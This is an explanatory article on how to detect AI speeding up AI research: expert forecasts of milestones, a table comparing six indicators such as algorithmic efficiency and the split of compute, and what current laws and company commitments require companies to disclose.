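Participants also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could speed up research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract reports a higher count, 17 of 25, but for a more loosely worded expectation. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would be a strong reason not to sell the AI. Others replied that companies need revenue to keep raising money.

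Coding was the most common milestone, and some of the examples are already out of date. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and Claude has since written a C compiler almost by itself. A company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours and guessed that it was five doublings away, which would mean spring 2027 at the researcher's assumed rate of four months per doubling. METR's figure was 27 hours in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach 40 hours about two months later, in January 2027, slightly ahead of the researcher's schedule. Most forecasters think an Automated Coder needs a much longer horizon than 40 hours.

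The milestones about ideas would be stronger evidence. One participant wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run, and verify that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Another would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if AI got better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. Success at either would suggest that AI was acquiring research taste, which matters more than coding for the later stages of takeoff. But it would be harder to agree that these milestones had been met, since experts can dispute whether an idea is new.

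### Six indicators compared

The table lists six of the most useful indicators, with an estimate of when each would change. The estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeoff.

| Indicator | How early it would move | Who can see it | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks AI does without human help | Early, though the last few points matter most | The company | Giving AI easier tasks, or a looser definition of "help" |
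| Uplift in controlled trials | As soon as AI helps, but results take months | Whoever runs the trial | People who refuse to work without AI |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Some months after research speeds up | The company; outsiders roughly, from released models | Better data, more researchers, larger training runs |
| Capability index of internal models | Once faster research has produced better models | The company and evaluators it invites | More training compute, new training methods, tuning to benchmarks |
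| Gap between internal and public models | Possibly before AI fully automates coding | The company and evaluators it invites | Safety delays, the cost of serving customers, launch schedules |
| Split of compute between experiments and training | Possibly early, if AI gives researchers more ideas to test | The company; outsiders can only estimate from spending | Cheaper training, or a change of research strategy |

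Measured algorithmic efficiency, for example, can rise even when a company's algorithms have not improved. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that had only increased the size of its training runs could therefore seem to have improved its algorithms fourfold.

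Scores on a capability index can also start rising faster without automated research. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster, an acceleration as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic.

The gap between internal and public models is even harder to interpret. One of the 25 interviewees, a forecaster, thought that using very advanced models only internally would be a sign of fast takeoff. But a company might also hold back a model because it was unsafe or too expensive to serve, and outsiders would see the same delay whatever the reason.

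The indicators would be more useful together, because one can rule out alternative explanations for a change in another. If algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast while staff numbers and experiment compute stayed on trend, AI would be the most likely cause. If experiment compute had also jumped, Tadepalli's explanation of Anthropic's progress would gain support. The split of compute would therefore be the most useful figure for settling the current argument about causes. In their later paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues add that estimating the returns to research effort requires knowing how companies divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

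Companies probably already track their computing power closely, so they could also publish how they split it in past years. An indicator that a company starts collecting in 2027, such as logs of researchers' time, would have no earlier values to compare with.

### What companies have to disclose

Very little of this is compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they can do so without publishing a figure for any of the six indicators. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the systems it covers, but not of the compute used for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite these laws and New York's RAISE Act, and conclude that mandatory reporting either covers internal research inadequately or fails to specify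 indicators.

Voluntary commitments go further, but they mostly oblige companies to assess their models and add safeguards. Anthropic has promised to discuss in its risk reports whether it has crossed its doubling threshold. OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for AI that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The three standards differ enough that companies with equally capable AI could report crossing them at different times.

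None of these laws or commitments requires companies to regularly publish the share of research AI does alone, measured uplift, algorithmic efficiency, internal capability scores, the gap between internal and public models, or experiment compute. Outsiders learn about these measures from disclosures that companies choose to make. OpenAI says it published its figures because the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies. Companies also give METR access voluntarily, though that access can be broad. For a risk report described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models. Evaluators with such access could measure the gap between internal and public models at all four companies at once, as long as all four kept agreeing.

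Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. This would make companies more willing to take part, but a total could hide the start of a takeoff at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry's average pace would rise by only 20%.

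Confidential figures could also be wrong. A company that feared government intervention might understate how much of its research AI does, and nobody outside could easily check. One remedy in the later paper is to place independent auditors or supervisors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Inspectors with access to internal records could track most of the six indicators as they changed, without waiting for a company to decide what to publish.
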